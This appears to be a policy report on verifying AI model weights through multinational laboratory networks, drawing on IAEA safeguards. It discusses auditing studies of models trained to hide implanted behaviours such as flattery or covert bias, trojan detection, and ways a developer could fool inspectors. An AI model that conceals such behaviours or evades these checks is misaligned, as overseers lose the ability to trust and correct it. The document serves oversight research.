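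If the game had included no harmless models, a team could have earned a perfect score by accusing every model. Taylor and colleagues warn that their numbers are too small to estimate error rates. Even if the three false alarms were independent, they would show only that the true false-alarm rate was probably above 37 percent.

### How the answer depends on the reference models

AuditBench is a much larger collection. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of an open-weight Llama model to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The combinations gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

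The investigator was an AI agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues could repeat the test as often as they liked. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58 percent with the best extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many different openings for the tested model to continue. Tools that read the tested model's internal state did worse, and some did worse than chat alone.

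How the researchers made the models mattered even more than the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents and with the weaker method against confessing, but in 22.2 percent on models trained on conversations and with the stronger method. A network that made all its reference models in one way could therefore greatly overestimate its laboratories' abilities. It should use several methods, including some that the laboratories don't know about.

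AuditBench has two other limitations as a template for a test round. It contains no models without an implanted behaviour, so it can't give a false-alarm rate. Its 56 main models are also all lightly altered versions of one Llama model, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow changes may be easier to find than behaviour that develops during normal training.

### Nineteen thousand models

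TrojAI came closest to a regular testing programme. Its organisers made 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and divided the models in most rounds into three sets. Teams received the first set to develop their detection programs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the second and ran each team's program on it in a sealed environment with no internet connection. NIST also kept a third set because teams could submit a new program roughly every 12 hours and gradually tune their programs to the second set. NIST has announced a similar sealed testbed where volunteers can try AI models on unseen data.

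False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A badly trained model makes systematic mistakes that look like a trojan, and some clean models develop similar weaknesses by accident. The organisers therefore set a minimum accuracy and left out models that fell below it. Besides the models they used, they had 28,235 that either missed this minimum or were surplus.

A network looking for undeclared training would find it easier to label its test models correctly than one looking for trojans, because a clean model can develop trojan-like behaviour by accident. A model trained from its own random initialization can't accidentally become a descendant of another model.

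The organisers trained models from scratch whenever possible, because trojans were significantly easier to detect in fine-tuned versions of one model. Those versions have similar weights, so a program could look for anything odd in how each differed from the shared parent. But training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so those were all fine-tuned. The rounds for them had only 194 models in total, none with more than 9 billion weights, while an earlier round with small language models had 2,664.

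### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes tested the same AI model, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1 405B, on school mathematics problems and compared their results. The three institutes belonged to a group of public bodies that test AI, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

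All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples first, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Singapore nevertheless measured an accuracy of 89.9 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for the UK and 96.4 percent for the United States. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had limited its output differently and extracted its final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2 percent.

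On a reading test, each institute deliberately wrote its own instructions for the model. The model scored 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The British and American results had stated uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3. If these are standard uncertainties, the difference between the two results has a zeta score of about 19, far above the limit of 3. The stated uncertainties evidently left out the choice of instructions, which affected the scores far more than chance did.

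Nobody could say which institute was right, because a model has no certified reading score. In a test of weight analysis, however, organisers who know that one model descends from another can mark a laboratory's answer right or wrong.

The institutes corrected their results by sharing code, which also made their later agreement weaker evidence. A network should collect and score every laboratory's first answer before the laboratories share code or discuss their results. The institutes suggested registering methods in advance.

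### Two later exercises

The two exercises that followed compared laboratories less directly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced what each of the network's ten members did. In the second exercise, on safety in different languages, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, and Australia also ran independent tests. Kenya and Canada mainly contributed language work and analysis, which may have been valuable but didn't repeat the measurement. Neither has a documented run of a model in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues found no other published exercises.

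The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on computer-security puzzles. The institutes first used common settings and then changed them one at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate most. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the models could process hardly helped.

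Faults in the tests may have had a larger effect than some of these settings. A keyword search found signs of such faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The report, which calls the two models E and F, also shows how easily coded names get mixed up. In its detailed analysis, more randomness in choosing words reduced Model E's success and left Model F's unchanged, but in its closing findings the two models are swapped. In an inspection, such a mistake could put the wrong developer under suspicion.

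Seah and colleagues also compared AI judges with human ones in a separate part of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of private information. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the second exercise, recommends testing an AI judge by varying the model, its instructions and their language. Laboratories can avoid much of this problem by reporting numbers on a fixed form, because nobody then has to interpret free text.

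The institutes have since agreed on some common practices. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the renamed network's first guidance document, which covers how to choose settings and score answers so that different evaluators' results are comparable.

### A test round for weight analysis

Suppose a developer claims that a model is only a fine-tuned version of a declared one. A network could test whether its laboratories can judge such claims as follows:

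1. The organisers prepare pairs of models. In some pairs, the second model really is a fine-tuned version of the first. In others, it comes from a separate training run, or from the first model followed by a large amount of further training. They also disguise some of the models, for example by reordering the hidden units.
2. They write a mock declaration for each pair, because nothing in the weights makes a training run undeclared. The same pair can appear with a true declaration in one round and a false one in another.
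3. Each laboratory registers its method, thresholds and comparison models. The organisers publish a cryptographic hash of the answer key, so that they can't change it later.
4. The laboratories receive the pairs under code numbers and have a fixed number of hours to analyse them. The organisers slip a few more pairs, unmarked, into the laboratories' real work.
5. For every pair, a laboratory fills in the same form. It gives the hashes of the files, the version of its program, the raw score and the probability that the declaration is false. It also gives a verdict, which can be "inconclusive".
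6. The organisers score all the forms before any laboratory sees another's results.

The unmarked pairs are the hardest part. Real suspect models will probably be very large, so a laboratory could recognise a small control at once. The organisers can make a large, truthfully declared pair fairly cheaply by fine-tuning a large open-weight model. For a large, falsely declared pair, they need two models from separate training runs, which they would probably have to borrow. They could then declare one to be a fine-tuned version of the other.

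A program that only reads stored weights gives every laboratory the same answer, so the network can measure the program's error rate once, in a sealed environment like TrojAI's, instead of separately in 16 laboratories, as isotope analysis would require. The test round can then check whether each laboratory handles files correctly and draws sound conclusions.

### Scoring the answers

In this round, a false alarm means rejecting a true declaration, and a miss means accepting a false one. The organisers should report the two rates separately. They should also report the share of inconclusive answers, because a laboratory could avoid both errors by answering "inconclusive" every time.

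They also need to check calibration, which means whether a laboratory's probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the declarations it calls 90 percent likely to be false, about nine in ten should be false. The Brier score measures this together with accuracy:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − truth)²

A false declaration counts as 1 and a true one as 0, and lower scores are better. A laboratory that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A laboratory that puts the probability that a declaration is false at 90 percent scores 0.81 for that answer if the declaration turns out to be true.

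TrojAI's organisers first relied on a stricter score, cross entropy, which becomes infinite if a program gives the correct answer a probability of zero. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The organisers later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one.

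That measure would not be enough for inspectors, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A program that gave every trojaned model 98 percent and every clean one 97 percent would get a perfect result, although its probabilities would be useless. Inspectors need realistic probabilities from a laboratory because they combine them with other evidence.

### How many models are enough?

As with blank samples, if a method raises no false alarms on 300 independent honest models, its true false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

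The easiest way to get 300 honest models is to fine-tune a few base models many times, but those models are not independent. If a method copes well with one fine-tuned version of a Llama model, it will probably cope with the next one too. A rule from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information is left:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number made from each base model, and r is the correlation between the method's errors on models with the same base. Every model counts as a separate test when r is 0, but all the models made from one base count as a single test when r is 1. The table shows how high the true false-alarm rate could still be after 300 correct answers.

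| The 300 honest models | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 base models, one version each | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 base models, 3 versions each | 1.2% | 2% | 3% |
| 10 base models, 30 versions each | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| 1 base model, 300 versions | 27% | 78% | 95% |

Nobody knows r in advance, so the organisers should use as many base models as they can. Training a hundred small ones from scratch would cost less than $20,000 by the earlier estimate, and fine-tuning them would add a little more.

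A useful estimate of the miss rate takes fewer models, because the miss rate doesn't have to be so small. If a laboratory catches 54 of 60 independent false declarations, its true detection rate is probably between 80 and 95 percent. But these models are more expensive, since each needs a separate training run or a lot of extra training.

### Why a flagged model may well be innocent

Suppose 1 model in 200 comes from undeclared training. A laboratory flags 90 percent of those models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among 20,000 models, 100 are undeclared, and the laboratory flags 90 of them. It also flags 199 of the 19,900 innocent ones. The share of flagged models that really are undeclared is therefore

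90 / (90 + 199) ≈ 31%

More than two thirds of the accusations would be wrong, even though the method correctly clears 99 percent of innocent models. If the true false-alarm rate were 4 percent, which testing 300 versions of ten base models might not rule out, only about 10 percent of the accusations would be right.

A test round can hide this problem. About half of TrojAI's models had trojans. In a round with that mixture, the same laboratory would be right 99 percent of the time when it flagged a model. The organisers should publish the false-alarm and miss rates so that inspectors can work out how likely a flag is to be correct for the models they examine.

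A second laboratory helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The next table is based on the assumptions that inspectors act only when both laboratories flag a model, and that the fraction of errors with a cause shared by both laboratories is the same for false alarms as for misses.

| Laboratories | Undeclared models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 31% |
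| Two, no shared errors | 81% | 98% |
| Two, a tenth of errors shared | 82% | 79% |
| Two, nine tenths of errors shared | 89% | 33% |

Inspectors can also make flags more reliable by being selective about which models they test. If a developer's electricity use or chip purchases make undeclared training more likely, the starting probability for its models might be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 200. A flag from a single laboratory would then be right about 91 percent of the time.

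## How could several laboratories examine the same weights without leaking them?

A laboratory may learn something about how a plant works from the few billionths of a gram of uranium on a swipe, but it can't build a weapon from them. A weight file, however, gives the laboratory the model itself. The laboratory can run the model, fine-tune it or pass it to a company in its own country, and the developer may never notice because it still has its own copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts weights among AI companies' core secrets because owning them directly brings economic and perhaps strategic benefits.

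Every extra copy of the weights adds to the risk of a leak. If each of 16 laboratories had a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. So unless a model's weights are already public, it makes sense to keep them in one place and run the laboratories' analyses there.

### Models that anyone can download

With open-weight models there is nothing to leak. A network could start on them tomorrow, and it would need nobody's permission.

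The inspectorate downloads the model and sends its cryptographic hash to the laboratories, which check their own downloads against it. The commonly used SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Large models usually come as dozens of files, including the configuration file and the vocabulary, so the inspectorate should hash each file and then hash the list of those hashes. It should also keep a copy of the model, because a developer can withdraw or replace a download after the analysis has begun.

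Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. The gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

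But these figures compare abilities. The developer of today's best closed model may never publish it, so a laboratory can't count on being able to download it in three months. A scheme limited to open models would miss the most capable models on sale, along with any that companies use only internally. It would also miss most undeclared training, since a developer that hides a training run has little reason to publish the result. The exception is a developer that publishes a model with a false account of its origin, as HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing.

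### Three ways to reach closed weights

For closed models, laboratories could send staff to the developer, send a program, or rely on hardware that certifies what ran on it.

| | Staff at the developer's site | Program sent to the weights | Hardware that certifies the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the site | Notes and results that the developer has checked | Results on a fixed form | A signed result |
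| What the developer must trust | The visitors | The program | The program and the chip's manufacturer |
| What the laboratories must trust | The computers and the file | That the developer ran the program on the right file | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine |
| State of the technology | Similar arrangements exist in other industries | Possible now on the developer's machines, but clusters that both sides guard were still a proposal in 2025 | Works for small models |

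### The laboratory inside the Rokkasho plant

The IAEA already analyses some samples at the site where it takes them. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, was designed to handle 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year, far more than any plant the agency had safeguarded before. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA discussed how to inspect plants of this size. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, report that the experts recommended, among other measures, an on-site laboratory for the inspectors, which would give faster results and save the cost of shipping samples.

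The laboratory is in one of the plant's own buildings. According to *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004), it measures the amounts and isotope ratios of the uranium and plutonium in the plant's solutions. It therefore checks declared material and does not search swipes for undeclared work. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, says the IAEA and Japan have run the laboratory together since 2005. The Japanese partner, the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), says that it and the IAEA analyse the samples independently so that each can reach its own conclusion.

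The inspectors share the operator's sampling system, so the IAEA added equipment that tracks each vial from the laboratory to the sampling bench and back. The equipment also confirms that the sample came from the right tank. Johnson and Ehinger list benefits for both sides. The inspectors can work with larger samples, return the waste to the plant's process and have less reason to fear tampering. The operator has less paperwork and less responsibility for handling the inspectors' samples.

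Europe has two similar laboratories, at Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France. *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories* (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues, 2010) reports that analysts from the European Commission's research centre worked there for more than 40 weeks a year. In the project's first decade they reduced the measurement uncertainty from about 1 percent to below 0.1 percent, so analysis done at the inspected site need not be worse.

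Sharing equipment at Rokkasho was harder because most of the jointly used measuring and monitoring systems had little or no protection against data tampering when they were installed, and adding it later raised costs significantly. Johnson and Ehinger conclude that inspectors may do better to own their equipment outright where they can.

The site also has only one such laboratory. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023) considers what would happen if the laboratory became unavailable while the plant was running. There would be too many samples to ship elsewhere, so the operator's own laboratory would have to analyse them, and the inspectors would need a way to verify the samples and the procedures. The arrangement is still untested in full commercial operation because Japan has repeatedly postponed Rokkasho's completion (nuclear-news,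 *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

### Visiting an AI developer

An on-site weight analysis might work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a room with computers that have no connection to the outside and copies the weight file onto them.
2. A team from the first laboratory brings its program and its comparison models. The developer searches the team for hidden storage devices.
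3. The team calculates the file's hash, runs its tests and fills in a form.
4. The developer checks that only the form leaves the room.
5. A team from another country comes later, confirms that the hash is the same and does its own analysis.

The laboratories would want to use their own computers, just as inspectors at Rokkasho prefer to own their instruments, because a developer's machine could report the expected hash while running the tests on a different file. But the laboratories couldn't take a computer away once it had held the weights. Both sides could seal it and leave it in the room, as the IAEA and Japan can do with highly sensitive design documents at Rokkasho.

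Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors of AI companies work on the premises or on devices that the company monitors. They cite the "clean teams" used in company mergers, which examine a rival's secrets and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. These arrangements need no new technology, but a multinational network may face a legal obstacle, because export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of a company's information. If American law barred a Chinese or Brazilian analyst from taking part, the second laboratory might also have to be American, and the network would lose much of the benefit of being multinational.

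The visitors would also need every comparison model on site. That is easy if the supposed parent is an open-weight model or belongs to the same developer. If it is another company's closed model, one of the two companies would have to let its weights leave its premises.

### Sending the program instead

Each laboratory writes a program, which the developer reads and runs on the weights, and the laboratory receives the results. Laboratory staff don't need visas to visit the developer, and the program keeps only what its authors told it to record.

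The developer can limit leaks by limiting the size of the answer. Suppose each answer can hold 1,000 bytes and the weight file is two terabytes. A dishonest program that filled every answer with stolen weights would have to run two billion times to get the entire file out. Smaller secrets are harder to protect, because the number of layers or experts in a model fits into a few bytes and might be useful to a rival. The developer therefore has to read the program as well as measure its output.

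A laboratory may not want the developer to read its test program, because a developer that knows the test can prepare the file to pass it, for example by reordering the hidden units. The easiest remedy is for the developer to give the inspectorate the hash of its file before seeing the program, so that it can't then change the file unnoticed. The IAEA has a similar rule at Rokkasho, where the operator should normally make its declaration before it sees the inspectors' measurements. Requiring the hash first protects a new test better than an old one, since developers will remember the programs they have already read.

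*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests another solution, in which a public AI model inspects private code for someone who isn't allowed to see it. The developer could then have a laboratory's program checked for leaks without reading it. The paper calls this a soft guarantee because the AI model may miss something.

The laboratories' main problem is that they can't see what the developer ran. The developer could run a laboratory's program on a file other than the weights, or make up a score. Sending programs from ten laboratories doesn't help if the developer runs all ten on the same wrong file.

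Baker and colleagues propose running such tests on a computing cluster whose security both sides can confirm. A lot of information could enter it, but only a little, such as a finding on compliance, could leave. They consider fixed tests more suitable than letting people explore the model freely, which would make secrets harder to protect. Fixed tests are less flexible, because a laboratory that gets a strange result must write a new program and wait for approval. In 2025, they still listed building these clusters among the open challenges.

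### Hardware that certifies what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a computer chip. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the chip encrypts the area's memory so even the computer's operating system can't read it. The chip can also sign a report of the software it has loaded. Anyone can use the manufacturer's keys to check the signature from a distance, a procedure called remote attestation.

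Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model without showing it to the tester:

1. The protected area starts up with software that everyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a report on both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts its program and test data, so that only the protected area can open them.
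3. The protected area calculates the hashes of everything it has received, runs the program and produces a single result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the result to those hashes, and a public log stores it.

A laboratory in any country can check the statement without visiting the developer or seeing the weights. The scheme should also work for comparing two companies' closed models, since each company could encrypt its own file for the same protected area without seeing the other's.

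Schnabl and colleagues ran a version of Llama 3.1-8B, with its weights rounded to four bits, in a protected area of a general-purpose processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the unrounded model on an ordinary graphics chip, and its text cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from using a general-purpose processor, and the protection itself only about doubled the cost. Newer graphics chips also have protected areas. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion weights on one of these chips, and the protection reduced its output by less than 3 percent when it served 64 requests at once.

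*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to run large models entirely in protected areas, because memory is limited and the models run more slowly. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far it has covered only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

Weight analysis may be easier than these trials suggest. A test that only reads stored weights doesn't have to run the model, so it can compare the two models one pair of matrices at a time. In Llama 3.1-8B, a feed-forward matrix takes up about 120 megabytes. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a comparison in protected hardware, but it would be a sensible first trial to run.

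The harder problem is whether laboratories can trust the manufacturer. The protected chips in these studies come from American companies, and a Chinese laboratory might reasonably wonder whether the American government could obtain a false signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that everyone can choose which signature to believe. This makes forgery harder, but it also makes theft easier because any one of the platforms could leak the weights. Suppose each of three platforms independently has a 2 percent chance of being broken. Someone could forge every signature only if all three were broken, which has a 0.0008 percent chance. The chance that at least one is broken, which could leak the weights, is about 6 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single platform.

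The machine's location matters too. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to a machine undermined the protections on several makers' chips, including NVIDIA's certificates. A developer has physical access to every machine in its own building, so the hardware would need guards or seals that both sides trust, much like the computers in the on-site arrangement.

### Is it the model in use?

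All of these arrangements can show which file a laboratory analyzed, but not whether the developer serves that file to customers. A developer could submit a properly declared model and serve a different one, and every laboratory would still correctly report that the submitted model was fine.

An honest developer's file may also not match, because the developer has rounded the weights to save money. Schnabl and colleagues address this by having the protected area do the rounding itself and sign a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the rounded version.

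A laboratory can check what a developer is serving by putting questions to the public service and comparing the answers with those of the submitted model. In one of several such tests by Cai and colleagues, a program trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from its rounded version. In earlier work, the same method had been right about 98 percent of the time for different models and about 80 percent for larger and smaller models of one series. The failure on rounded models hardly matters to inspectors, since rounding isn't training. They would care much more about a version of the submitted model with a great deal of further training, and none of these figures shows whether the method could detect that.

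A developer could also send only some requests to the undeclared model. If it sent 1 percent of them there, a laboratory that could recognise every substituted answer would need about 300 questions to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Real tests are much less sensitive. Cai and colleagues tried one statistical test that did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a model with rounded weights.

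*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this kind of partial substitution. Honest services also change a model's answers, for example by adding hidden instructions or adjusting how randomly the model picks words. These changes tend to affect all the answers, whereas partial substitution leaves a few that look odd for the claimed model. The method looks for those few, and it detected low rates of substitution with a modest number of questions while limiting false alarms.

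A laboratory gets stronger evidence if the service also returns the probability of each token. The laboratory can then run the submitted model on the same text, on site or in protected hardware, and compare the probabilities. Ordinary customers can't do this with a closed model because they can't run it themselves. But many services return few probabilities or none. A developer that recognises the laboratory's questions can also send them to the submitted model while serving everyone else a different one, so the questions have to look like ordinary use and come from ordinary accounts.

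Protected hardware could close this gap for the answers it produces. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the hardware blocks any model with the wrong hash and signs every answer, so a customer can confirm which model produced it. A developer could still run an undeclared model on unprotected machines for its own staff, who wouldn't ask for a signature.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking every use of a model is difficult. The approach it considers most promising is to keep the weights in a few monitored places, with security good enough to stop the developer's own employees from taking them out. This works for models the inspectors know about, but not for undeclared models, which would never have been in those places.

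Brundage and colleagues describe a similar limit in their four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the second level, auditors confirm that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed, but they can't detect undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems. Detecting large hidden runs requires the third level, at which auditors account for the company's use of computing power over several years. Brundage and colleagues consider that at least very difficult today.

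Inspectors at the Rokkasho plant could not rely on samples alone either. The experts who planned for such plants recognised that measurements would be too insensitive to detect missing plutonium in time. The IAEA therefore centred its approach on continuous monitoring, and by 2010 the plant had more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras.

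## Who could run such a network, and with what powers?

A laboratory that examines AI models could have excellent methods and still never receive a model from an undeclared training run, because the developer has no reason to hand it over. The IAEA's laboratories don't have this problem, because inspectors collect dust samples for them. A network for AI models would need an organisation with similar powers, and no current candidate has all of them.

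### What the laboratories get from the IAEA

The IAEA gives its laboratories five things that they couldn't provide for themselves:

- a legal right, under each state's safeguards agreement, to enter sites and take samples;
- a department that assigns the code numbers and keeps the key to them;
- declarations from each state to compare the results with;
- evaluators who make that comparison and know what else the agency has learned about the state;
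- a board that receives the findings and can act on them.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member states. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The IAEA can't punish anyone itself, but if the Board believes that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action.

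In Iran's case this process was slow, and it began with outside information rather than laboratory analysis. IAEA inspectors learned where to look only after an opposition group revealed the secret nuclear programme in 2002. They then found violations, but governments took more than three years to agree on the next step, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006.

For AI models, a few pieces of such a system exist, but they belong to different organisations.

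| What the IAEA provides | Closest equivalent for AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal access | The European Commission's right to request access to a model |
| A keeper of the codes | None, though NIST kept sealed test models for TrojAI |
| Declarations | Developers' notices to the European Commission about training runs above 10²⁵ operations |
| Evaluators | The Commission's AI Office |
| A board of states | None. Under a White House accord, a committee of the company's own board reviews compliance |

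The European Union has the most legal power to run such a network. Article 92 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to it and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The Commission could therefore ask two laboratories to examine the same weights. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a developer in California or Hangzhou that lets only its own staff use a model may never have to notify the Commission. The Commission would also write the rules, choose the experts and judge the results, so a foreign government might not accept its conclusions.

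### The institutes and their network

The group of public institutes that tested Llama-3.1 405B together is the most obvious candidate to run a network. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. The new name describes the members' work, which is now mostly the science of measuring what AI systems can do.

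The members of the institutes' network are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya and Singapore also take part in the IAEA's laboratory network. China and Russia are in the IAEA's network but not the institutes' network.

The institutes could take on some of the work of a laboratory network. They already compare results, and their first guidance document is meant for outside evaluators as well as themselves. They have also begun to discuss what to keep secret. In a paper described by AISI, the Canadian institute argues for publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive test data, partly to keep that data out of model training. A network that used blind control models would need a similar rule. But the members have agreed to improve measurements, not to investigate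 each other's companies. No developer has to declare anything to the group, and only a few members ran models in the joint exercises.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Government bodies usually do this, but a Chinese developer accused of hiding a training run would cite that statement as evidence of bias. Foreign laboratories also can't check whether the most advanced models follow American rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government has not published those rules.

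Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can test a closed model before its release, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.2. But a developer that agrees to have its model questioned may still refuse to have the weights read, which is much more intrusive.

In February 2025, several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). "AI partnership" is a broad term, so these agreements do not yet amount to a rival testing network, but they give China a group of states with which it could build one. Two networks that never exchanged samples would be worse than a single network that included both sides, because each side could dismiss the other's findings.

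### Auditors that the companies hire

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection:

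1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

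This is a little like the IAEA's arrangement, with measurements, evaluators and a board. But the company hires the auditor and its own committee receives the findings, as if the operator of an enrichment plant chose the laboratory and read the results in private.

The accord had no dates at first, but the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board review by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

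An auditor under the accord will check whether a company's controls work, which is different from looking for undisclosed training runs. The published commitments also don't require a second auditor to repeat the first one's work. But the auditors may get regular access to closed models on the companies' own premises, which the institutes lack. If an auditor already has a secure room there, adding a weight analysis would be a fairly small step.

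The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they have picked. Government institutes also test some models, so "entirely" is an overstatement, but the conflict of interest is real. The proposed clearinghouse would give evaluators accreditation, funding and independence. Accreditation would do part of what qualification does for the IAEA's laboratories, and separate funding would let auditors report bad news without risking their income. The clearinghouse would still need a right to see the weights, because accreditation alone wouldn't stop a company from turning an auditor away.

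### Talks between Washington and Beijing

None of these candidates covers both of the leading AI powers, so a network would depend heavily on what the United States and China agree directly. Their talks in September 2026 were due to be the first official ones on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials met shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, during which the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

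*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Both give the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage mentions declarations, inspections or laboratories.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went slightly further on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models as well as set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month.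 Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Sharing test methods would be useful, but Chinese and American laboratories that used the same program would make the same mistakes. They could instead exchange models with a known history, and each side could test its own methods on them. Neither country would have to reveal a closed model, because each could train small reference models to exchange.

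### What the published proposals would inspect

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure and has caught every known attempt at a serious violation. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most notably when the IAEA concentrated on declared sites.

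That record is encouraging but thin, because Baker counts at most a few such attempts. If there were three and inspectors caught all of them, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent. Any violation that nobody has discovered would also be missing from the count.

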